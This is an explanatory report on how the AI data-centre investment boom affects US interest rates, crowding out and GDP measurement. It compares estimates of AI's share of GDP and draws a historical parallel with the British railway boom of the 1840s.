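# The AI investment boom and the wider economy: data centres' share of GDP, interest rates and crowding out

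## Saving, investment and interest rates: the background

The AI investment boom is the surge in spending on data centres and their chips, servers, networking and power supply that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centres), mainly Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) was about $200 billion in 2024 and could approach $1 trillion by 2027, according to projections cited in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026). Since 2025 they have also borrowed heavily to pay for this spending.

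Economists have long studied whether interest rates rise, and who ends up with less, when one group of firms suddenly wants to invest far more than before. Their tools are at least a few decades old and apply to data centres much as they applied to railways. Most research on the current boom concerns the United States, where the companies spending the most are based.

### Where the resources come from

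Everything that a country produces in a year goes to one of four uses:

Y = C + I + G + NX

Y is output (GDP), C is what households consume, I is investment, G is what the government buys, and NX is exports minus imports. A new data centre counts in I. If companies build $300 billion more of them in a year, the two sides still have to match, and only a few things can give:

- Idle capacity. Unemployed electricians and half-used factories go to work, Y rises, and nobody gives anything up.
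- Consumption. Households spend less out of the same income.
- Other investment. Builders put up fewer houses, offices and ordinary factories.
- Government purchases.
- Imports. The country buys more from abroad, or exports less, and NX falls.

Imports matter a good deal here because so much of a data centre's cost is hardware. When an American company buys $10 billion of servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $10 billion and net exports fall by $10 billion, so American output does not change. The Taiwanese sellers, or whoever they pass the dollars to, now hold $10 billion of claims on Americans, so the United States has in effect borrowed from abroad to buy the servers.

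National saving is output minus consumption and government purchases, so the equation also means that investment equals national saving plus the country's net borrowing from the rest of the world. Brooks (2026) does the same accounting by sector in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, adding up the net saving of households, financial firms, other companies and the government. The total is the current account balance, which is the country's net lending to foreigners or borrowing from them.

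All of this is accounting, and it holds in booms and slumps alike, but it doesn't show which item will adjust. The interest rate mostly determines that.

### How saving and investment set the real interest rate

Saving and investment depend on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. When it rises, some projects become unprofitable, so firms and home buyers want to invest less. Savers earn a higher return, so they may save more, although this response is usually weak. The real rate settles where desired saving equals desired investment.

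Economists use this account to explain long swings in rates as well as short ones. Rachel and Smith (2017) attributed the long fall in real rates before the pandemic to a global rise in desired saving, caused by demographics and rising inequality, and a fall in desired investment, caused partly by cheaper capital goods. An investment boom raises desired investment, which pushes real rates up.

How far an AI investment boom raises interest rates depends on how much more people save as rates rise. Suppose the economy is at full capacity and AI companies invest an extra 2% of GDP whatever it costs them to borrow. Suppose also that a rise of one percentage point in the cost of capital cuts other investment by 1.1% of GDP. *CBO crowding out framework* (Crouzet, 2025) reports this figure, which the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the agency that prepares economic estimates for the US Congress,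 uses when it studies government deficits. If saving rises by *s* per cent of GDP for each point on the interest rate, the rate must rise by 2 / (*s* + 1.1) points for saving and investment to match again.

| Rise in saving per point of interest (% of GDP) | Rise in the real rate (points) | Extra saving (% of GDP) | Fall in other investment (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
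| 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The middle row follows from CBO's own numbers. If savers do not respond to higher interest rates at all, every dollar spent on data centres displaces a dollar of other investment. If savers or foreign lenders respond strongly, rates barely move and most other projects go ahead.

The figure of 1.1 is also uncertain. Crouzet, a finance economist at Northwestern University, collected estimates that run from 0.2 to 2.5. Under the middle row's assumption about savers, the low estimate gives a rate rise of about 2.5 points and the high one about 0.6. He also found that investment and real rates are, if anything, slightly positively correlated in the raw American data. A surge in the desire to invest raises both at once, so a chart of rates against investment cannot show how much a higher rate deters investors.

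The example also holds savers' plans fixed, but an AI boom probably changes them. The S&P 500 index of American shares rose 80% between ChatGPT's release and late July 2026. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, told Horwich that people spend about 3 cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth, which would add between 0.5% and 1% of GDP to consumption each year. Saving would fall by the same amount, so the interest rate in the middle row would have to rise by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points instead of 1.2.

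### The natural rate, the policy rate and the Treasury yield

The discussion so far has used a single interest rate. In practice there are many, and arguments about AI often go wrong because people mix them up.

The natural rate, written r* and pronounced "r-star", is the real short-term interest rate at which the economy runs at capacity with stable inflation. It is the rate in the example above once booms, slumps and other temporary disturbances have passed. Rachel (2025) notes that some economists use the term for the rate over the next year or two and others for the rate in the distant future, and that it can refer to safe or risky assets and to one country or the whole world.

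Economists cannot observe r* directly, so they have to estimate it. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, use the prices of inflation-protected government bonds to estimate the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. By many estimates, including theirs, r* has risen by roughly one percentage point in the United States since 2020.

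CBO (2026) has a rule of thumb for what moves it:

Δr* = 2.45 Δa + 1.59 Δh − 0.61 Δs + 0.43 Δk + 0.015 Δd

Here a is the trend growth rate of productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital), h the trend growth rate of hours worked, s the private saving rate, k capital's share of income and d federal debt as a percentage of GDP, all in percentage points. One extra point of productivity growth raises the natural rate by about two and a half points, a very large effect, whereas debt must rise by more than sixty points of GDP to raise it by one point. The coefficients depend heavily on the period from 1995 to 2004, when, in CBO's judgement, monetary policy was neutral on average, so they are a guide to the effects of modest changes but a poor guide to an economy that AI has transformed.

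The policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets, which in the United States is the federal funds rate. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, argued in Brookings' *Why are interest rates so low?* (2015) that the Fed has little freedom to choose the level of interest rates. If it holds rates above the natural rate, borrowing costs exceed what new investments can earn and the economy slows, and if it holds them below, the economy overheats and inflation rises. To avoid both, a central bank has to follow the natural rate, or its best guess of it.

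CBO models the Fed's interest rate decisions as a rule. The Fed's target rate is the natural rate, r*, plus inflation, plus half a point for each point of inflation above 2%, minus a point for each point of unemployment above its normal level. With r* at 1%, inflation at 3% and unemployment at its normal level, the target is 4.5%. Each quarter the Fed closes a fifth of the gap between its current rate and the target, so a rise in r* eventually raises the policy rate by the same amount, but this takes several years.

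The Treasury yield is the annual return on US government debt, usually quoted for ten-year bonds. In Brookings' *Why are interest rates so low, part 4*, Bernanke splits the yield into expected inflation, expected real short-term rates, and a term premium. The term premium is the extra return investors want for buying a ten-year bond instead of ten one-year bonds in succession. In early January 2014 the ten-year yield was 3.2% and the estimated term premium was 1.6 percentage points, which left 1.6 points for expected short-term rates, including inflation. If investors expected 2% inflation, they also expected real short-term rates to average about minus 0.4% for a decade.

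The term premium can change independently of expected short-term rates. It rises when investors fear unexpected inflation, and it also depends on the supply of long-term bonds and the demand for them. After 2008 the Fed bought long-term bonds in bulk, and the ten-year term premium fell by a total of about 1.1 percentage points on the days it announced such purchases. During 2014 the ten-year yield dropped even though expected short-term rates rose slightly, because the premium fell by more. Long yields can also move without a change in the policy rate, as in October 2026, when the ten-year yield fell from 5.29% to 4.94%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October* (2026).

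An AI boom could push up Treasury yields by raising the natural rate, by raising inflation, or by adding long-term bonds to the market that investors are reluctant to hold. These channels have different consequences, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### Crowding out, classic and reversed

Crowding out happens when one borrower's or spender's demand reduces the spending of others. In the classic form, the government runs a deficit and sells bonds, and households buy them with savings they would otherwise have put into companies. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Capital Crowd Out Effects of Government Debt* (2021) describes this shift as a swap in savers' portfolios.

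Government borrowing only partly displaces private investment. In 2014 Jonathan Huntley of the Congressional Budget Office reviewed the evidence on the effects of an extra dollar of federal deficit. Private saving rises by 43 cents, according to the summary in Conversable Economist's *How budget deficits reduce investment* (2014), and private investment falls by 33 cents, according to the summary by the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group. Foreign money covers the remaining 24 cents or so.

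CBO now traces the process through interest rates. It estimates that a one-point rise in the ten-year Treasury yield raises private borrowing rates and the return that shareholders require by 0.8 points. That raises the user cost of capital, the yearly cost of using an asset, by 6.6%, and private investment falls by 4.6%. Private investment is a little under a fifth of American GDP, so the loss is around 0.8% of GDP, in line with the figure in the example above.

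In 2026 investors began to talk about the reverse, private borrowers displacing the government. The market strategist Ed Yardeni blamed hyperscalers' bond sales for part of that year's rise in Treasury yields. "Capital flowing into corporate bonds is capital not flowing into Treasuries," he wrote in a note that Ma (2026) quotes in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the same companies as "almost yield-agnostic" because they expect such high returns on AI that they hardly care what interest rate they pay.

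The word "reverse" is slightly misleading, because when yields rise the Treasury usually pays more interest rather than borrowing less. If the hyperscalers do not cut back either, the people who spend less are those more sensitive to interest rates, such as home buyers and ordinary companies. It makes little difference to them whether the extra borrowing comes from the government or from technology companies. It matters to the country, however, because a deficit that pays for consumption leaves it with less capital, while a data centre that displaces an apartment block leaves it with a different mix of capital.

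Borrowers can also crowd each other out without any change in interest rates. A data centre needs electricians, steel, transformers and memory chips, and a firm that bids for them raises their price for everyone else. This is the resource channel, as distinct from the financial channel, which works through borrowing costs. Horwich reports that Apple and Nintendo both blamed the cost of memory and storage when they raised prices in 2026. Even a company with no debt can lose out this way. The distinction matters for policy because lower interest rates would help builders who cannot get a loan but would not relieve a shortage of electricians.

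### The fixed pool of money

Yardeni's sentence describes money incorrectly, though it sounds like common sense. It implies that there is a fixed amount of money to lend, so any money Meta borrows is unavailable to the Treasury.

When a bank lends $100 million to a company that is building a data centre, it records a loan that the company owes and a deposit of the same amount that the company can spend. It does not take the money out of anyone's savings account. When the company pays its contractors, the deposit moves to their banks. Banks create around 80% of the money in the British economy in this way, according to the Bank of England's *How is money created?*. In *Money creation in the modern economy*, McLeay, Radia and Thomas argue against the textbook account, in which banks collect deposits from savers and lend them out. In a passage that the campaign group Positive Money reproduces,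 they add that a household that puts more into its bank account gives banks nothing extra to lend, because the shops where it would have spent the money receive that much less.

*Banks are not intermediaries of loanable funds* (Jakab and Kumhof, 2019) compares models in which banks lend out savers' goods with models in which banks create deposits as they lend. In the first kind of model, bank balance sheets can grow only about as smoothly as saving does. In the data they swing far more, which fits the second kind of model better.

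Hyperscalers mostly borrow by selling bonds, which neither creates money nor uses it up. If a pension fund pays Meta $100 million for its bonds and Meta spends the money on contractors, the same $100 million is then in the contractors' accounts. They, or anyone they pay, can still use it to buy Treasury bonds.

The mix of assets that investors own has changed. Together they now hold $100 million more of long-term debt, which has more duration, meaning that its price falls further when interest rates rise. They may want a higher yield to carry that risk. *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026), an anonymous newsletter, argues that the bond market is short of willingness to hold duration and that a shortage of saving plays no part. The first claim is persuasive, since adding long-term bonds to the market is the reverse of the Fed's bond-buying. If removing those bonds lowered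 the term premium, adding them should raise it, although by how much depends on the amounts.

A new loan can raise total output only while there are idle workers and machines. The saving that matches the investment then appears afterwards, as the contractors' unspent income. At full capacity the loan still creates a deposit, but the electrician hired with it has to leave another site. In the Bank of England's phrase, banks create "money, not wealth". Wages and prices start to climb, and the central bank raises its policy rate until others spend less. This is the same adjustment as in the saving-and-investment example, except that the Fed raises the interest rate, whereas in the textbook the market for savings does. If the Fed did not raise it, inflation would limit spending by reducing what people's money could buy.

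In the summer of 2026 the US economy looked much closer to full capacity than to slack. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was still above the Fed's 2% target, and unemployment had held steady. In Horwich, McKay judged that AI had so far added more to demand than to what the economy can produce.

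## How much of GDP goes to AI data centres

Published estimates of American spending on AI range from 0.5% to 5% of GDP, and most of that range comes from differences in definition. Some economists count data centres and what goes inside them, some count every computer and software licence that American businesses buy, and some start from the worldwide spending of five companies. US GDP is a little over $30 trillion a year, so each percentage point is more than $300 billion.

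The estimated rise in interest rates depends on which figure is used. In the middle row of the saving-and-investment example above, extra investment of 2% of GDP raised the real interest rate by 1.2 percentage points, while an extra 0.8% of GDP would raise it by about 0.5 points.

### What the estimates count

The most useful narrow estimate, from the research group Epoch AI, is that AI investment inside the United States was about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026 (Juniewicz, 2026, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*). Investment in all computing infrastructure, for AI or anything else, was about 1.5% of GDP, up from an average of 0.7% between 2015 and 2022.

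The 0.8% has three parts:

- Data centre buildings, from the Census Bureau's survey of construction spending.
- Computers. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American national accounts, publishes business investment in computers and related equipment, but servers and office laptops share the same line. Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in that line's share of GDP and attributes everything above the trend to AI.
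- Networking equipment. The official series mixes data centre switches with other telecoms equipment, so Epoch AI works backwards from company accounts. The switch maker Arista has 19% of the world market for the main type of data centre switch, which implies a market of about $36 billion a year, and Epoch AI assigns 70% of it to the United States.

That last step looks unreliable, but $25 billion is less than 0.1% of GDP, so an error there would hardly matter. The trend line for computers matters much more. If businesses would have bought more office machines anyway, the 0.8% estimate is too high, and if they are delaying replacements to pay for AI, it is too low. Epoch AI points out that since mid-2023 the computer series has closely followed US imports of AI chips and the US sales of Nvidia, the main chip designer, which is good evidence that most of the excess is AI spending. The method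 will become less accurate over time, though. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff, caution that other trends will gradually distort comparisons with a baseline that ends before the boom.

In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, start from the same construction survey. They use a rule of thumb that the building is a quarter of a data centre's cost and the equipment three quarters, so they multiply construction spending by four. This gives 0.5% of GDP in mid-2025. Adding the factories that make chips and other computer hardware brings the total to 1%, and adding all the other IT equipment and software that businesses buy brings it to 5%, slightly above the previous peak in 2000.

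A second BIS bulletin, *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), puts data centres and hardware factories together at a lower 0.8% of GDP in the United States and at over 1% in Australia. A decline in factory building may explain part of the drop, since *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth* (Knightley, 2026) reports that technology construction other than data centres has fallen since the end of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chip plants.

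Jessica Rindels and David Mericle of Goldman Sachs expect AI investment of about $600 billion in 2026, or about 2% of GDP, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect*. Axios does not list what the total includes. Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, also arrives at about 2%, by comparing the roughly $150 billion of capital expenditure that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together reported for the first quarter with US GDP in that quarter. By May, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had told investors to expect combined capital expenditure of between $490 billion and $520 billion in 2026, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

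Another widely cited figure, 4% of GDP, covers information processing equipment and software. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) and several others use this grouping of BEA categories as a stand-in for AI.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Where | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues, January bulletin | Mid-2025 | Data centre buildings and equipment | US | 0.5% |
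| Juniewicz | Q1 2026 | Data centre buildings, above-trend computers, networking | US | 0.8% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, July bulletin | Latest in July 2026 | Data centres plus IT hardware factories | US | 0.8% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, January bulletin | Mid-2025 | Data centres plus IT hardware factories | US | 1% |
| Juniewicz | Q1 2026 | All computing infrastructure | US | 1.5% |
| Ropes & Gray | Planned for 2026 | All capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta | Worldwide | about 1.6% |
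| Klein | Q1 2026 | All capital expenditure of five hyperscalers | Worldwide | about 2% |
| Goldman Sachs, in Axios | Forecast for 2026 | AI investment, no breakdown given | Not stated | about 2% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | 2025 | Information processing equipment and software | US | about 4% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, January bulletin | Mid-2025 | All IT equipment, software, data centres and IT factories | US | 5% |

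### From company accounts to national accounts

Companies' spending figures are the most up to date, and reporters quote them most. Dividing them by US GDP is misleading because the companies build data centres all over the world. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, and its vice chair, Brad Smith, said only that more than half would be spent in the United States. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that about half of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States.

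Two adjustments explain most of the gap between Klein's 2% and Epoch AI's 0.8%. The first is to count only spending in the United States. If that is 70% of the five companies' total, the share Epoch AI uses for networking, 2% becomes 1.4%, which is close to Epoch AI's 1.5% for all computing infrastructure. The second is to subtract the 0.7% of GDP spent on such infrastructure before the boom, which leaves about 0.7%. The match is partly luck, because hyperscalers also buy things other than computers, many other firms buy computers, and these errors offset each other.

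Amazon shows how large the first error can be. It is consistently the biggest spender, yet Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is warehouses and delivery. Capital expenditure also includes land, which GDP leaves out because buying it produces nothing. Only the agent's fee and the work done on the site count towards GDP.

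Leasing, by contrast, can make company totals understate AI investment. A hyperscaler that rents a finished data centre from a developer may record little or no capital expenditure, even though someone has built and equipped it. Soto and colleagues expect this understatement to grow as hyperscalers lease more. The national accounts don't have this problem, because the BEA records a new building whoever owns it.

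### Software, research and prices

Software accounts for most of the gap between 1.5% of GDP and the figures of 4% or 5%. American businesses invest roughly three times as much in software as in computer hardware, and a large part of that pays for payroll systems, databases and other programs that have little to do with AI. Knightley points out that the equipment part of the category also includes medical instruments, photocopiers and printers. A figure of 5% is a fair measure of how much the United States invests in information technology, but it is several times what the country spends on AI data centres.

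The definition of AI investment used here leaves out research and software. When OpenAI rents Amazon's computers to train a model, the national accounts can treat the rent as research and development, which is a form of investment. Building the data centre also counted as investment, in an earlier quarter. GDP properly includes both, since the data centre is now producing a service. But adding them together would overstate how much labour and material AI uses, because the rent largely repays Amazon for the building and the chips.

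Rising prices inflate the dollar figures too. Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that computer prices, which had previously been falling, were rising at an annual rate of 13.1% in the report on the third quarter of 2026. The same GDP report showed business investment in computers growing at 37.4% after inflation. Together, these rates mean that dollar spending was growing at about 55% a year, with higher prices accounting for more than a quarter of the growth. Investment as a share of GDP in current dollars includes these price increases. This is the right measure for borrowing, since companies have to finance what they pay, but it exaggerates how many more machines they are getting.

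### How the import correction works

Imported servers add nothing to American output, so economists subtract them when estimating what AI investment adds to GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install. Roughly two thirds of that is the server rack, and the rest is land, building, electrical systems and cooling. If a company imports the rack for $3 million and buys everything else in the United States, the investment directly adds about $1.5 million to GDP, minus the cost of the land.

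1. Investment rises by $4.5 million.
2. Imports rise by $3 million, so net exports fall by $3 million.
3. GDP rises by $1.5 million, which is what people in the United States produced.

Statisticians subtract imported servers only because they have already counted them under investment, but people often misread this second step as a drag on growth. *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, wrongly concludes that AI spending was holding American growth back. It cites analysts at the firm Euler, who put the subtraction for AI equipment at about 1.5 percentage points of growth in the third quarter of 2026.

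A category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. Carpinelli and colleagues report that investment in information processing equipment and software grew at an annual rate of 36% in the first quarter of 2025. This investment was 4% of GDP, so it contributed about 1.4 percentage points to growth. But imports of computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 236% that quarter, and subtracting them reduced the contribution from more than one point to almost 0.3. The corrected contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They estimate that investment net of these imports accounted for an average of around 20% of GDP growth over the nine months, though their rounded figures, 1.1 points out of 7.5, work out closer to 15%. Consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the same three quarters.

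The United States imports much of this equipment even though Nvidia designs its chips there, because firms in Taiwan and elsewhere in Asia make the chips and others build them into servers abroad. Server imports in 2025 came largely from Mexico and Vietnam.

The correction is cruder than it looks, partly because of timing. A server that is imported in March and installed in a data centre in June is counted in inventories in between. Inventories are part of total investment, so GDP is still correct, but they are not part of investment in computers. Subtracting each quarter's imports from that quarter's computer investment therefore gives too small a number for the first quarter and too large a one for the second. This may explain part of the jump from 0.3 to 0.6 in 2025.

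Households buy some imported computers, and these should not be subtracted from business investment because they were never counted in it. Soto and colleagues therefore scale the trade figures down by *w* = CG / (CG + CS), where CG is imports of capital goods and CS is imports of consumer goods, with the same adjustment for exports. If capital goods made up 60% of the combined total, they would subtract 60% of computer imports. This method estimates the business share of computer imports from trade in all kinds of goods, and it probably subtracts too little because servers now dominate the computer trade.

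Carpinelli and colleagues raise two further problems that suggest official GDP is too low. First, part of the price of an imported server is Nvidia's profit on the design, which is earned in the United States and should count as an American export of services. If statisticians miss that export, subtracting the import removes American income from GDP along with the foreign work. Second, statisticians may misclassify some servers as parts that a business uses up, in which case they subtract the import without ever having added it.

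The trade data partly support this second worry. By mid-2026, according to Knightley, the United States imported over $40 billion a month more in computers, computer parts and semiconductors than it exported. That is at least $480 billion a year, or about 1.5% of GDP, as much as Epoch AI's estimate for all computing infrastructure, including buildings. Some of the semiconductors go into cars and some of the computers into homes, so the two totals need not match, but they are close enough to suggest that the investment figures miss some hardware.

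A high import share reduces crowding out through competition for workers and materials, because a server assembled in Mexico doesn't take electricians or steel away from American builders. The buyer still has to pay for the server, often with borrowed money.

### How much of recent growth came from AI

In the best-known estimate, from September 2025, Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software were 4% of US GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. He also calculated that without them the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*).

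Both percentages can be true because one describes the level of GDP and the other its growth. In the data available at the time, the economy had grown at an annual rate of about 1.6% over the half-year, and 92% of that is 1.5 percentage points. The share is high largely because total growth was slow. Had the economy grown at 3%, the same 1.5 points would have been half of it. The BEA has since revised its growth estimates to 0.1% for the first quarter of 2025 and 4% for the second, or about 2% on average (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). If the contribution of technology investment is still 1.5 points, it is now about three quarters of growth.

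Furman expected that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, so other sectors would have grown more. "In very rough terms that could maybe make up about half" of the growth that the boom supplied, he wrote. In an interview transcribed in Buyside Digest's *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*, he called the 92% a "mechanical accounting exercise" and added that without the boom the country would also have imported fewer chips. His estimate, which headlines quoting the 92% leave out, implies that AI was responsible for roughly 0.7 points of growth before allowing for imports, and less after.

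Goldman Sachs's economists think even this is too high. Its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, described AI investment's contribution to growth in 2025 as "basically zero", according to Gizmodo. In September 2026, he and a colleague put it at about 0.1 percentage point in Goldman Sachs's *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI*. Rindels and Mericle think the usual claims exaggerate both AI's contribution to growth and how much other activity it displaces.

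These statements refer to official GDP. In 2025 Goldman's analysts estimated that AI had added $160 billion to true American output since 2022, or about 0.3 percentage points a year, but that official GDP had captured only $45 billion of it, or 0.1 points a year (Fortune, 2025). Goldman's low number therefore partly reflects what official statistics leave out, which fits the suspicion that they miss some hardware and some of Nvidia's income.

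Other forecasters give higher estimates. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to US GDP in 2025. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, estimated AI spending's share of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026 using several definitions. The broadest, which included all information processing equipment, software and data centre construction, gave a share of 50%. Counting only computers and software as equipment reduced it to 44%, and subtracting net imports reduced it to 36%, which he rounds to a third.

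Quarterly estimates vary widely. By the Fed staff's method, which covers software, data centres, power facilities and computers, AI-related spending added about 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025, but imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, when the whole economy grew at 2.1%, imports subtracted 0.45, leaving 0.73, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Expressing these contributions as a percentage of growth makes them harder to compare. By the latest BEA figures, growth in the last quarter of 2025 was only 0.2%, so 0.14 points is about 70% of it, although AI's net contribution was only a fifth as large as in the following quarter.

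Software probably explains much of the gap between the estimates of a third and nearly nothing. Americans write most of the software that American businesses buy, so subtracting imports removes little software spending but most server spending. Knightley assumes that most of the increase in software spending is due to AI, and Soto and colleagues include all software because the national accounts don't separate AI software from the rest. Business spending on software was rising every year long before ChatGPT, so both estimates are likely too high. After subtracting imports, AI investment seems to add several tenths of a percentage point to annual growth, well below what the gross figures imply.

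AI also raises GDP outside the investment figures. Knightley estimates that households spend an extra $144 billion a year, about 0.4% of GDP, because their shares have gained value. He assumes that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth. He uses half of McKay's figure because the richest fifth of households own most of the shares and spend little of their gains. Data centres also sell services once they open. Carpinelli and colleagues measured what the technology industries produce instead of what buyers spend. They found that these industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, about 40% of growth in that half-year, though the industries include a great deal besides AI.

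The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the latest quarter with data, up from 2.2% in the second (BEA, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). The BEA raised its first estimate of 3.4% mainly because investment and consumer spending were stronger than it had first estimated. The first estimate already showed business investment growing 12.7%, the fastest since 2020 (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026).

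Yet the net contribution of AI hardware and software was close to nothing. The economist Menzie Chinn finds in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. His calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, where most of the American work is. The quarter was also unusual because importers hurried to bring in equipment before a 15% tariff, due on 4 December, on products made from polysilicon, the raw material of chips. Hardware of this kind made up 28% of all American imports in the quarter, by Euler's count, against 23% for a broader group of AI-related products in 2025. Some of this hardware was probably still in warehouses at the end of September, and will count as investment in computers only when companies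 install it.

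## What earlier investment booms did to interest rates and other spending

The AI boom, at 0.8% of GDP, is still small compared with the largest investment booms of the past two centuries. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees of the BIS compared the increase in AI-related investment up to mid-2025, about 1% of GDP including chip factories, with six earlier booms. The American shale oil boom of a decade ago was about the same size, while IT investment in the 1990s rose by twice as much. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's mining boom of the 2000s were each more than five times the size of the AI boom.

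Railways and telecoms are the closest parallels, because private investors paid for most of a new network before anyone knew what it would earn.

### British railways in the 1840s

The British Parliament authorised 91 miles of new railway in 1843 and 4,538 miles in 1846. Construction lagged, and spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) puts this at 7.3% of GDP, while *Bubbles and Leverage* (Campbell, 2010) cites an older estimate of 6.7%. Both percentages rely on modern reconstructions of GDP, which nobody measured at the time. On either estimate, the peak was at least eight times AI investment's current share of GDP.

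Individual investors supplied almost all the money, buying their shares in instalments. A buyer paid a deposit of less than a tenth of the price and promised the rest whenever the company called for it. At the market's peak in August 1845, according to Campbell, almost two hundred new railways had shares on the London exchange, and the deposits on those shares would have paid for fewer than twenty of the railways. Most of the calls therefore came after share prices had begun to fall, and prices dropped further in the weeks when companies made calls.

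Short-term interest rates rose sharply in 1847. The Bank of England's lending rate went from about 3% in January to 8% in late October (Dornbusch and Frenkel 1984, *The Gold Standard and the Bank of England*). The government's long-term borrowing cost moved much less. The price of consols, bonds that paid £3 a year for ever, fell from £94 to £79 over the same months, so their yield rose from 3.2% to 3.8%. By 1852 the yield was back at about 3%.

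Dornbusch and Frenkel trace the crisis mainly to the failed harvest of 1846:

1. Merchants imported much more food, and total imports rose from £87 million in 1846 to £112 million in 1847.
2. They paid foreigners in gold, and the Bank's gold reserve fell by about 40% between January and mid-April.
3. A law of 1844 required gold behind every extra banknote, so the loss of gold limited what the Bank could lend.
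4. The Bank raised its rate and rationed loans in April. In October the public rushed to hold banknotes, and the Bank nearly ran out of them.
5. On 25 October the government let the Bank exceed the legal limit. The panic ended, and by late December the rate was down to 5.7%.

Railway building made the squeeze worse. The economist John Stuart Mill, whom Dornbusch and Frenkel quote, thought that payments for food and cotton had taken money out of the loan market just as railway companies were borrowing from it. Read (2023), in *The 1847 Crises*, adds that a government loan for famine relief in Ireland competed for the same money. Railway building was also heavy in 1846 and 1848, when interest rates did not reach 8%, so the harvest probably mattered more.

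Many people at the time believed that railway calls were depriving other trades of money. James Morrison, a merchant banker and member of Parliament, warned in 1847 that railways would outbid everyone for loans, and asked "how were the manufacturers of the country to go on?" A street ballad reproduced on the website Songs from the Age of Steam describes factories on short time while shareholders struggle to "keep up the Railway Calls".

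The annual figures support this only weakly. The table combines Odlyzko's series for GDP, investment and prices with the trade figures in Dornbusch and Frenkel. The last column shows what households and the government bought, calculated as GDP minus investment plus the trade deficit, adjusted for consumer prices.

| Year | Railway investment (£m) | Other investment (£m) | Purchases by households and government (1845 = 100) |
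|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 13 | 33 | 100 |
| 1846 | 30 | 39 | 99 |
| 1847 | 44 | 44 | 89 |
| 1848 | 33 | 38 | 105 |

Other investment rose alongside railway investment until 1847. It fell by 14% in 1848, but wholesale prices fell by about as much. Households bought around a tenth less in 1847, when consumer prices were 23% higher than in 1845. Their purchases recovered fully in 1848, when food was cheap again but railway spending was still above its 1846 level. This suggests that food prices were the main cause of the drop. These figures are rough (the trade figures leave out shipping income, for example), and annual totals can miss a few bad months. They also cannot show how much other firms would have invested without the railways.

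Britain had idle workers when the boom began, after several years of depression, which helps explain why so much building displaced little other spending. But merchants who relied on short-term credit suffered. More than fifty corn merchants failed in August and September 1847 after food prices dropped and credit tightened, according to Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

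The railways themselves cut back most. A report that Odlyzko cites estimated that they would have spent about £64 million in 1847, £20 million more than they did, if they had not had unusual difficulty raising money. In October 1848 several leading companies announced that they would not go ahead with much of their planned construction.

In 1847 the government also cut its spending on relief in Ireland, where about a million people died in the famine. Historians usually blame the government's belief in free markets, but Read (2015) argues in *Laissez‐faire, the Irish famine, and British financial crisis* that economic pressures triggered the decision. If so, the strain on credit did far more harm than the investment figures show, although the railways were only one source of that strain.

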